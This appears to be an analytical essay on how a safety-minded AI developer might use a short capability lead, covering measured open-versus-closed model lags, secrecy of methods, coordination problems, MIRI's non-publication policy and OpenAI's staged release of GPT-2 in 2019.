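# What a safety-focused inventor could do with a lead of a few months

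## What a lead is and how much of it can be used

In artificial intelligence, a lead is the time between the first developer gaining a capability and the second matching it. The capability can be a level of skill at a task, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, or a method that gives models many skills at once, such as training them to reason at length before they answer. Leads usually last months, and seldom years, because several well-funded companies in the United States and China build similar systems in similar ways.

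While a lead lasts, one organisation decides who may use the new system, how much testing comes before release and which safeguards go in. The lead ends when a follower, meaning any other developer, reaches the same capability by copying or independently. After that, the first organisation makes these decisions only for its own version. An inventor who cares about safety has to work out how many months it has, and then what to do with them.

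A trained AI model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Others, including the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, publish open weights, which anyone may download. A developer that publishes weights can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the safeguards, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

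Misuse by people is one reason to want time, and alignment is the other. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A capable system that pursues something else is dangerous even when the people using it are careful.

### Three clocks

An inventor has to track when it first has the capability, when outsiders learn that the capability exists, and when a follower matches it. The lead is the time between the first of these events and the last. Outsiders can learn of the capability at any point in between, and they often do so well before release.

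Counting the lead of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from its release date leaves out at least four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, lists o3 with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. For almost four months, rivals knew that a model of this standard existed and could plan accordingly, but they could not buy access to it. OpenAI must also have had the model for some time before December.

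A rival may learn only that an invention is possible, or it may learn roughly how it works. Once the inventor sells access, a rival can also train its own model on the original model's outputs, which is called distillation.

### From the total lead to the usable lead

The usable lead is the time the inventor can spend on safety before a follower catches up. It equals the lead the inventor would have if nobody else heard about the invention, minus any time that is lost because others do hear or that can't be spent on safety.

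The first part of a lead goes to testing, because a developer does not know everything the new model can do on the day training ends. Testing can also underestimate a model. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it examined, and it says that its results probably understate their abilities slightly. An inventor who stops at the first round of scores can underestimate its own system in the same way.

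An announcement also helps followers. Once they know that something works, they can drop other projects and move people and computing power onto it. If they need *m* more months when the news breaks, and the news cuts that time by a fraction *f*, the inventor loses *f* × *m* months of its lead, so the loss is greater when followers have further to go.

The last deduction is a reserve. The inventor cannot see its rivals' calendars, and a rival may already have the capability and be keeping quiet about it. A safety plan that needs every day of the estimated lead fails if the estimate is a few weeks too generous. So:

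usable lead = total lead − recognition − (*f* × *m*) − reserve

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has a total lead of six months. It spends the first month finding out what it has and announces the result at the end of the second. Followers would have needed four more months, but the news lets them finish in three, which shortens the lead by one month. The laboratory keeps another month in reserve, which leaves three usable months of the original six.

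The deductions take up a larger share of a short lead, because recognition and reserve do not shrink with it. If the same laboratory had a total lead of four months, with everything else unchanged, followers would need two more months at the time of the announcement and would save half a month, leaving a usable lead of a month and a half. Cutting the total lead by a third therefore halves the usable lead. Work done in advance helps, because safety tools that a developer builds before it has the capability use up none of the lead.

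### A large laboratory and a small group with a new idea

The inventor in that example is a large laboratory that is ahead on today's methods. Its rivals already know the general method. They lack a bigger training run, better data or some unpublished tricks, but they are probably working on all of these anyway, so an announcement changes their plans only moderately. The laboratory should also recognize what it has fairly quickly, since it owns tests designed for this kind of model, but its total lead was never long.

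A small group might find a new kind of AI, the possibility that concerns the safety researcher Steven Byrnes. Its total lead might be years, because rivals would have to learn the idea before they could copy it and believe in it before they would spend money on it. But recognition is slow, because an early version may do worse than established systems on the usual tests and the group may not be able to afford a large trial. The reserve is also harder to set, because no leaderboard shows whether somebody else is pursuing the same idea.

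Most importantly, the small group has far more to lose from disclosure than the large laboratory. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the group has a total lead of 24 months, needs three months for recognition and keeps two in reserve. If it kept the idea secret throughout, it would have a usable lead of 19 months. But suppose the idea gets out after six months. Companies with vastly more computing power, which would have needed another 18 months to find it themselves, now need only a fifth of that time. The group loses more than 14 months, which leaves a usable lead of under five. By comparison, complete silence would have given the large laboratory only one extra month.

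### What the measurements show

Nobody publishes a direct measurement of leads in this sense, since possession dates are mostly private. The nearest substitute is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. Epoch AI measures this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. An earlier Epoch analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

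Epoch's test for catching up was lenient. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark scores and counted an open model as level with an older leading model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap grows from four months to six. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider still, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

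Epoch AI has also measured how long each model stays at the top of the index. GPT-4 stayed there for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, stayed for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest of those stays, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The seven-week median is better evidence about turnover than about leads, because Epoch counts a change at the top even when a company overtakes itself. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was in front for 194 days in a row. Counting by model therefore makes some leads look shorter than they were. Others can look longer, because a rival can draw level with a leader without passing it. Epoch also treats any increase in score as a change of leader, including some increases within the margin of error.

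AISI's figures on cyber attacks are more relevant because they cover a capability that directly worries governments. In mid-2026 AISI compared open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best models of four months earlier. On the networks it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in its tests of open models from January to September 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and it says the results don't support conclusions about capabilities outside cyber.

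Later figures do not show the gap closing any further. In a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, reported by The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The gap looks smaller on general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) gives an estimate that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies get better at blocking distillation. This forecast deserves less weight than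 the measurements.

### Why a lag on benchmarks is not a lead in a method

These numbers depend heavily on the measure used. In the month of its release, GLM-5.2 was anywhere from about three and a half to seven months behind. On AISI's tests it was four to seven months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that, on another index, it matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. In Epoch's table it scores 152.7, slightly below the 153.4 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, though the margins of error overlap heavily.

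A lag also measures only the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, so the newest closed model may be much further ahead. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on yaroslavvb's index, the leading closed model had already scored 60. Two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. AISI notes that its lag figure of four to seven months does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

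The comparison between open and closed models also leaves out other closed laboratories. The closest follower is often one of these, and it may catch up long before any open-weight developer does, so the lag can overstate the lead. The lag is also counted from release, so it misses the time the inventor held the model privately, which understates the lead. I don't expect these two errors to cancel exactly.

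Finally, most of the models in these comparisons were built in much the same way, so the lag between them mainly reflects how long a developer with less money takes to carry out a plan that everyone knows. When a method is new, rivals also need time to discover it, which benchmarks don't measure. Once they have the idea, they may move faster than the usual lag suggests. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* gives a small example. Open-weight models took more than a year to reach the level of GPT-4, but the first really capable open reasoning model came only four months after OpenAI showed its first, o1-preview, in September 2024. A large laboratory can therefore use the 2026 figures, three to seven months before deductions, as a rough guide, but a small group with a new idea can learn very little from them.

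### What the months have to pay for

A safety tax is the extra time or money that a safety measure requires, or the performance lost by using it. Any extra time uses up part of the usable lead, so a measure that takes longer than the usable lead will not be ready when the follower catches up.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, a list from 2017, gives a sense of how large the tax could be. It imagines a team that could have a self-improving AI within a year if it were reckless, and lists discoveries that would force the team to stop and rebuild. For instance, the team wants an alarm for dangerous lines of thought but cannot read the system's thoughts, so it has to retrain the system to make them legible. Or the system turns out to be easy to trick, and hardening it takes many months. An accompanying note concludes that a careful group would need a lead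 of more than a year. The author warns that the examples came to mind on one particular day and are not a representative sample. They also concern human-level AI rather than ordinary new models. Still, several of the repairs would each use up a lead as long as those Epoch and AISI measure.

An inventor therefore has to choose how to use the lead. It can release the system in stages and study the effects of each step before taking the next. It can give defenders early access so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. It can build safety measures into the first version, hoping that followers will copy them, or put the time into alignment research, the case the researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls Plan C. These uses all draw on the same few months. Secrecy is the exception because it is meant to lengthen the lead. The inventor has to decide on secrecy first, because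 it cannot take back an announcement.

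## Keeping the method secret

Secrecy lengthens the inventor's lead by delaying the moment when followers hear about the invention and speed up. Followers keep working in the meantime, so the news saves them less time when it comes. In the earlier example of the large laboratory, the news cut rivals' remaining time by a quarter, so each month of secrecy adds about a week to the lead. In the example of the small group with a new idea, the news cut rivals' remaining time by four fifths, so each month adds more than three weeks.

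How long an inventor can keep an AI invention secret depends on which part they try to hide. The parts range from the fact that it works to the finished model weights, and they leak in different ways.

### From the bare fact to the weights

The hardest part of the secret to keep is that the method works. A rival who doesn't know this must gamble on an approach that may fail. The secret gets out through a product, a test score, a remark to investors or a sudden change in whom the company hires. Rivals can even infer it from silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

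The central idea is the next level of detail below the fact. It might be, for example, that a model learns to reason at length if it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. A follower without the idea has to search for it and may look in the wrong place. Ideas spread mostly when the people who know them move. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread. He also noted that researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations, and that this is probably most true of the most capable young researchers. A laboratory that forbids publication therefore risks losing some of the people who know the idea to employers who could then use it.

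The training recipe is the set of choices that make the idea work: which data to use, in what order to train, which settings to pick and which plausible variants to avoid because they failed. Followers who have only the idea must repeat many of the experiments behind those choices, which takes computing power and time. Departing staff also take the recipe with them, but usually in pieces, since few people know all of it.

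Without the code and data, a rival has to write its own software and collect or generate its own training examples. A strong rival can do this. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that capable groups can reconstruct code from a paper, so publishing the code mainly helps less capable ones. Once the inventor sells access to its model, a rival can also partly replace the missing data by training on the model's outputs, which is called distillation.

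A follower who has everything except the weights must still pay for the training run. OpenAI relied on this obstacle in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2. Weights get out when the developer releases them, a thief copies them, or somebody with permission to use them passes them on. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a public forum, about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers.

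The choice of layer depends on whom the inventor wants to slow down. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. A deep insight helps strong groups that were close to finding it. Code helps weaker groups, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. An inventor who wants to stay ahead of other large laboratories should therefore guard the fact, the idea and the recipe most closely, while one who mainly fears criminals should start with the weights and the code. Both have to guard against theft of the weights, because a rival who steals them no longer needs the method, which ends the lead immediately.

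### Whom publication helps

Bostrom's main argument for secrecy is that sharing algorithms tightens the race between developers. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ greatly only in computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose that an adequate way of controlling an advanced AI takes six months to design, build and test, and that this work can begin only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a comfortable lead can do the work and stay ahead, but in a tight race it would fall behind a developer that skipped it. The same applies to safety measures that reduce performance. If the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version, only a developer well ahead of the others can use it and keep its lead while looking for a better method.

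The number of competitors matters as well as how close they are. A larger group near the front is more likely to include a developer willing to go ahead without safeguards, and its members will find it harder to agree to wait. If all the work is published, the most careless person able to use it determines how soon a system is running. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* illustrates this with a story. The careful Dr. Good works out the principles of AI, publishes them and holds off on building anything until the safety work is done, but Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and switches the system on.

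Shevlane and Dafoe ask the narrower question of whether a publication does more to help people misuse a technology or to help people prevent its misuse. They wrote when many AI researchers were defending openness with arguments from computer security, where experts usually publish software flaws after giving the maker time to fix them. That practice works because a fix often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates, and because attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

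In other fields these conditions fail. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Plans for a uranium centrifuge help a country make a bomb but do not help its neighbour build a shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to these cases than to software, because its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. For example, people recognise each other by voice, and criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. A software update cannot change that habit. Software that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of cases in AI. They do not consider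 the wider benefits of open science, which also matter when deciding whether to publish.

That conclusion needs some adjustment for the systems of 2026, since the capability that most worries governments now is finding and exploiting software flaws, and disclosure usually favours defenders in software. But a report of one flaw calls for only one repair, while a published method for finding flaws lets every attacker search every program, including old programs that nobody maintains, and defenders have to fix all the flaws. Experience in computer security therefore supports telling software makers about particular flaws, but offers little support for publishing the method.

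Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision the whole field should make. This seems right for setting norms, because otherwise everyone could use the same excuse. But an inventor planning how to use a lead of a few months still needs to know how soon others will publish, because its own secrecy is useful only until then.

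### When several groups know

A well-known attempt at voluntary secrecy in science failed in 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard, working in New York, suspected that uranium atoms release neutrons when they split, which could make a chain reaction and a bomb possible. In February he asked Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same question, not to publish any such result. Joliot's team published evidence of the neutrons in March. Szilard and his colleague Enrico Fermi, whose teams had also found them, held back their own papers and tried again to persuade the French. Joliot replied that the proposal came too late, because the American press had already reported related work. In April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, and two days later two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

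Joliot opposed the German government, which shows that a secret can fail without bad motives. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a result, and each estimates, with some error, whether it would do good. If they all act on their own estimates, the person with the most favourable one decides the outcome, and that estimate is likely to be too favourable. The more people who can act alone, the more likely it is that one of them goes ahead by mistake, even if all are careful and want the same thing.

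Suppose five groups know a result, and each has a 5% chance per month of publishing it. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.95^5, or about 77%, over one month and 0.95^30, or about 21%, over six months. A single group with the same monthly chance of publishing would have a 74% chance of keeping the result secret for six months. The table gives the six-month chance for other numbers of groups.

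| Groups that know | Each publishes with 1% chance a month | Each publishes with 5% chance a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 74% |
| 2 | 89% | 54% |
| 5 | 74% | 21% |
| 10 | 55% | 5% |

These figures assume that the groups decide independently. Groups that talk to each other and share their reasons for caution may keep a secret longer. But a rumour that one of them is about to publish can make the others hurry to get the credit first, and then the secret gets out sooner than the table suggests.

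The calculation also applies within a single organisation. If a hundred employees know the method and each has a one in a thousand chance per month of letting it out, the secret has a 55% chance of lasting six months. This risk is the reason for rules such as those in the *Information Hazard Policy* of Conjecture, an AI company. Staff on secret projects may tell colleagues only that they work on something secret, and ideally nobody knows how many such projects exist unless they need to. These rules reduce the number of people who can leak a method, but also the number who can notice a mistake in it.

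Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position compare their reasons before acting, or follow a rule that leaves the decision to the group. Someone who cannot consult the others should at least ask why none of them has acted yet, since their restraint is evidence that the action is a bad idea. All of this requires knowing that the others exist. Szilard knew whom to write to, but a laboratory with an unannounced AI method often doesn't know who else has it, and asking around would reveal that the laboratory has it.

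### MIRI's policy of not publishing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on AI alignment, has tried keeping its research secret by default. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

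MIRI was looking for new foundations for AI that would make systems easier to understand and align, but it could not tell in advance whether its insights would also make AI more powerful. It explained the difficulty with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that keeps track of rounding errors, makes results more reliable without making computers faster, so an insight of this kind is safe to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a picture, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. If MIRI's work turned out to resemble probability theory, publishing it might speed up the technology MIRI feared, perhaps years later.

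The policy was also meant to help the researchers think. Some of them, including MIRI's director Nate Soares, had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose effects on AI capabilities they had not yet examined. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. MIRI also expected to save time by not explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders.

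MIRI listed the drawbacks in the same document. Recruiting would be harder, researchers elsewhere would lose useful insights, MIRI would get less feedback from them, and donors would have less to judge it by. Keeping secrets would also cause social difficulties and extra administration. MIRI expected these drawbacks to be substantial, but it still predicted that secrecy would significantly speed up its research overall.

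Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main non-public project had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and he did not name secrecy as a possible cause. He said that part of the reason for losing hope was that the work was moving too slowly. This counts against the prediction that secrecy would speed it up, but there was no comparable open project to show whether publication would have made it faster. Most of MIRI's research remained undisclosed in 2020.

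In its 2024 strategy, MIRI repeated this verdict and put policy and public communication ahead of research, but did not assess its secrecy policy. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one employee gave the personal opinion that the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. According to *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, nobody outside MIRI really knows what it tried in some areas of research, or why it failed. Anyone who has one of the same ideas today may spend years learning that it doesn't work.

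MIRI's ideas never became a capability that others wanted to copy, so its experience provides little evidence about how well secrecy protects a lead, though it does offer some about the drawbacks of secrecy over several years. *Thoughts on The Weapon of Openness* reviews an essay in which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argues that secrecy is tempting in the short term but weakens those who rely on it, because it protects their errors from criticism. An inventor with a six-month lead has less time to go wrong in this way than a research programme that stays closed for years.

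### Objections and replies

A company that sells access to its system reveals that its method works, but it can still slow competitors by hiding the details and limiting what customers see. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. An open rival still followed within months. An inventor who wants to keep the secret longer has to delay the product, which requires other funding and investors who are willing to wait.

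Secrecy also keeps out people who could find faults. Bostrom thinks secrecy damages safety more than capability. A developer soon learns if its system fails at a task, but it can keep believing the system is safe for much longer, because fewer tests would prove it wrong. Outsiders are also less likely to share the developer's optimism. Commercial secrecy makes the problem worse. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how, around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began restricting what staff could publish, and how communications teams can delay safety research that might alarm the public or help a competitor.

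Much of this damage is avoidable, since a developer can publish its safety techniques while keeping the training method secret. Bostrom regards openness about safety techniques as clearly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. A developer can also bring in a few outside researchers under a duty of confidence, but each one adds to the risk of a leak. If the small group with a possible lead of 24 months has a 5% chance per month of leaking its idea, it can expect about 11 usable months on average. If it tells four other groups that are equally likely to leak, the average falls to just over three. If all five groups can reduce their chance to 1% a month, the average returns to about 11. Outside scrutiny is therefore practical if the outsiders are few and much more careful than usual.

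Many people object to secrecy on political grounds. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considers it justifiable to fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI and determine its values. This fear was also a reason for founding OpenAI, whose co-founder Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible. Bostrom accepts that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he doubts that it would spread power evenly. If everyone has the algorithms, those with the most computing power gain the most. And if enough computing power is available and only one last insight is missing, openness makes it more likely that a small group supplies it and wins. He suggests that developers be open about their goals, plans and governance, which gives rivals no technical help. This answers only part of the objection, because outsiders have few ways of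 checking whether a developer keeps its promises while its method stays secret.

An inventor who keeps a method secret may also be wrong about the danger. MIRI worked hard to make sure that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, was not dangerous before releasing it, although the theory involved no practical engineering. MIRI has admitted that some of its worries looked paranoid or silly afterwards. An inventor in doubt still has a good reason to wait, because they can publish later but can never take a publication back. But as MIRI itself noted, the later it releases a finding, the less time others have to build on it and the more likely they are to duplicate the work. A company that profits from secrecy also has an interest in believing that its method is dangerous. Setting a fixed date for people with no stake in the profits to review the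 decision would limit both honest and self-interested misjudgments.

### When secrecy buys months and when only weeks

Secrecy gives an inventor extra months when rivals lack the idea and would not soon look in the right place. It also requires that few people know the idea and that no product draws attention to it. Szilard had more success with secrecy under these conditions in 1940. He and his colleagues at Columbia University kept quiet about their finding that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, set it aside and relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much this set them back. Everyone in the field already knew that a chain reaction might be possible, but the secret was a detail of the method, and the people who knew it had agreed to keep it.

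A small group with a new kind of AI could be in a similar position as long as it tells nobody. Secrecy becomes harder when the group needs more computing power than it can afford, because investors and cloud companies will want to know what the computing power is for, and any of them could leak the idea. The group should therefore do as much of its safety work as possible before it raises money for a large trial.

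When a large laboratory works on today's methods, secrecy usually delays its rivals by only weeks, because they are already working along the same lines. Secrecy is also hard to keep when hundreds of employees may know the method and the laboratory needs to sell the product. Withholding the weights can cause a longer delay for people who cannot afford a training run, but they are seldom the ones who end a laboratory's lead.

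When to stop publishing matters for both kinds of inventor. Bostrom points out that if dangerous AI is still far off, whatever a developer publishes today would probably have spread anyway by the time it matters. A developer could therefore publish freely at first and stop later, but it could not then credibly promise to share everything in the end. Stopping too late is the greater risk for a group with a new idea, because its early papers may already contain what rivals lack.

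## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

An inventor who decides against secrecy can still release a system in stages. OpenAI called this "staged release" in 2019, when it published GPT-2 over nine months. The model is very weak by 2026 standards, but few developers have documented a release so fully, and later work on release practice often starts from this case.

GPT-2 continues a text by predicting one word after another. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it was trained on text from 8 million web pages and could write several coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose. Only about half of its attempts were reasonable on subjects that are common on the web, and it did badly on technical ones. It also sometimes described fires burning under water. However, a user could discard the failures or fine-tune the model by training it further on a narrower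 set of texts. OpenAI fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, and the resulting model wrote reviews on request.

### What OpenAI feared and what it held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and produce spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this by hand, but a language model would make it much cheaper to do in bulk.

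OpenAI immediately published a technical paper, the smallest of the model's four versions and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. So rivals learned on the first day that the method worked and roughly how. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model anyway, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the implications of such models.

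In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and said it was not sure the decision was right. It had no plan for stages until May, when it released the second version and described staged release as releasing a family of models gradually, with time after each stage to evaluate the effects. It also began sharing the two largest versions privately with research partners.

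| Date in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the first six months, legal agreement for sharing models |
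| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A model for detecting GPT-2's output, updated report |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version and how much human help this took. It also considered how soon others would build and publish something similar, whether anyone was misusing the smaller model, and how much people wanted a larger one for good purposes. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version, so withholding that version would have achieved little. OpenAI did not set a threshold for any of these considerations. In August it said that misuse of the latest version or a finding by a partner could still change its plan to release the full model, but it did not say how serious either would have to be.

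### What the studies found

Four research organisations worked with the unreleased model. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% reflects the combined work of a person and the model.

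Cornell also asked readers to score the credibility of text from different versions out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version got 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the last increase was small and gave this as a reason for releasing the full model. This reasoning is sound for a single step, but a developer who divides a release into enough small steps can always say that the next one adds little. From the 355-million version to the full model, credibility rose by 0.84 points, more than four times the last increase. The survey also measured how convincing readers found the text, while much of OpenAI's worry was about the cost of producing such text in large quantities.

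Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists could use GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. This showed that extremists could use the model this way, but not that any wanted to or that the propaganda would persuade anyone. Anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same kind of fine-tuning.

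Detection was the main countermeasure under study. OpenAI trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell the full GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. The detector recognised about 95% of GPT-2's texts. OpenAI thought this was too low for a detector used alone, and had earlier estimated that a system in real use would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

Suppose, for example, that a website has a million posts, that a machine wrote 1% of them, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the machine-written posts and 95% of the posts by people. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, so about five out of six flagged posts were written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, the detector flags 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 posts by people, so people wrote about one in eleven of the flagged posts.

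Detection would be even harder in real conditions. OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to classify and that fine-tuning a model lowered the detector's accuracy, which the University of Texas at Austin was also studying. Publishing the detector helped other researchers, but it also gave adversaries something to test their texts against. OpenAI therefore wanted to combine detectors with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text. Middlebury's results support this approach, since even inaccurate detectors could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

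The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and OpenAI ran its own tests for bias on gender, race and religion. It put the results into a model card, a short document describing a model's known problems to users. OpenAI also looked for misuse of the versions it had released. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. For downloaded copies, it relied on what users revealed in public.

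### Working with other developers

Staged release also depended on what other groups did with their own models. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. Several developers had adopted similar limits, and for a few months the size that OpenAI had already released served as an informal limit for others. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release a large version of its GPT-2 conversation system. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news, and held back its larger versions. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and pointed out that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

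OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Companies had to talk candidly about unreleased systems, and they often did not know whom to contact or what process to follow. Because OpenAI had already announced its model, other groups at least knew they could approach it.

The agreement was informal, and a single group could end it. The student Connor Leahy rebuilt GPT-2 and decided not to publish his version, but in August Vanya Cohen and a colleague published theirs, OpenGPT-2. Shevlane's dissertation *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, treats this dependence on coordination as a central feature of staged release. Shevlane argues that scientific norms make such arrangements insecure, because researchers are expected to publish their software promptly with their papers and get credit for doing so.

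OpenAI had more direct control over its partners. In August it published a legal agreement for non-commercial model sharing that other organisations could adapt. Such an agreement lets outsiders study the full model before the public gets it, and saves each laboratory from negotiating terms from scratch.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics objected that GPT-2 was easy to rebuild. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful here for that reason, though it might set a precedent (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Events that autumn support her view, since other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

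Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's research partly supports this. Detectors became more accurate and robust when they trained on text from larger models, and OpenAI gave detection as a reason for publishing the full version. But researchers could do this training without the weights. In May OpenAI had published about 250,000 sample texts for each version and setting, including texts from the full model, and its own detector was based on a different, smaller model. Cohen's objection is therefore strongest for the months before May and for detection methods that need the original model.

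Others called the staged release a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the attempt to design a gradual release but questioned whether it deserved "all the fanfare". The announcement brought OpenAI a lot of attention, and the harm it warned of did not appear during the nine months. On the other hand, OpenAI itself published results that made its alarm look excessive, including the lack of misuse. Its motives also don't affect what the partners measured.

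Many people compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which had made pictures easier to fake without ruining public trust. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that faking media had never been so easy and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. It agreed with OpenAI that judging the risk of misuse takes people from several fields.

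OpenAI mainly replied that GPT-2 was practice for later, stronger models. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that developers of much more powerful AI would need many past examples of how to handle risky research, and that OpenAI had to create them because there were none. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, of which OpenAI was a member, also called the release a useful experiment.

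This reply answers the objection about replication, because a rehearsal can succeed without preventing anything. But a rehearsal with a fairly harmless model doesn't test the hardest decisions. No study found a harm serious enough to stop the next stage, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped. Rivals did get ahead of the release, but by then OpenAI had little to lose by continuing with its plan. A company with a valuable product and a competitor about to release the same thing would find it much harder to wait.

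### What the nine months taught and what they prevented

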